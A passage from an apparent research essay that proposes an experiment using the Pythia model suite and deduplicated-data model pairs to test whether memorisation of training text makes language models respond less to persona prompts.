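None of these studies measured both memorisation and the response to personas in the same models. An experiment that did so could use models of several sizes that learned from the same data. The eight Pythia models are suitable, and *Emergent inabilities?* (2023) already used them to follow performance on the inverse-scaling tasks over the course of pretraining. The experiment could work as follows:

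1. Give all eight models the same post-training, because base models often don't recognise a persona prompt as an instruction.
2. Measure how much training text each model can still reproduce, using the test with matching openings.
3. Have each model perform the same tasks with and without personas, several times each.
4. Measure how much the personas change the outputs, how well each output matches its persona, and how varied the outputs are as a set.

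If the larger models memorised more and responded less to personas, that would be the first direct support for the argument. But other abilities also change with size. For example, larger models tend to follow instructions better, which could hide a harmful effect of memorisation.

The experiment therefore also needs models of the same size that have memorised different amounts of training text. Removing duplicates from the training data is one way to produce them. Carlini and colleagues compared models with 1.5 billion parameters trained with and without duplicates. For passages that occurred fewer than 35 times in the original data, the model trained without exact duplicates recalled 1.2%, while the model trained with them recalled 3.6%.

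Researchers could give the same post-training and personas to such a pair. If the model that had memorised less followed its personas more closely, memorisation would probably be part of the reason personas are weak. If both followed them equally closely, memorisation would be an unlikely explanation, at least in models that small.
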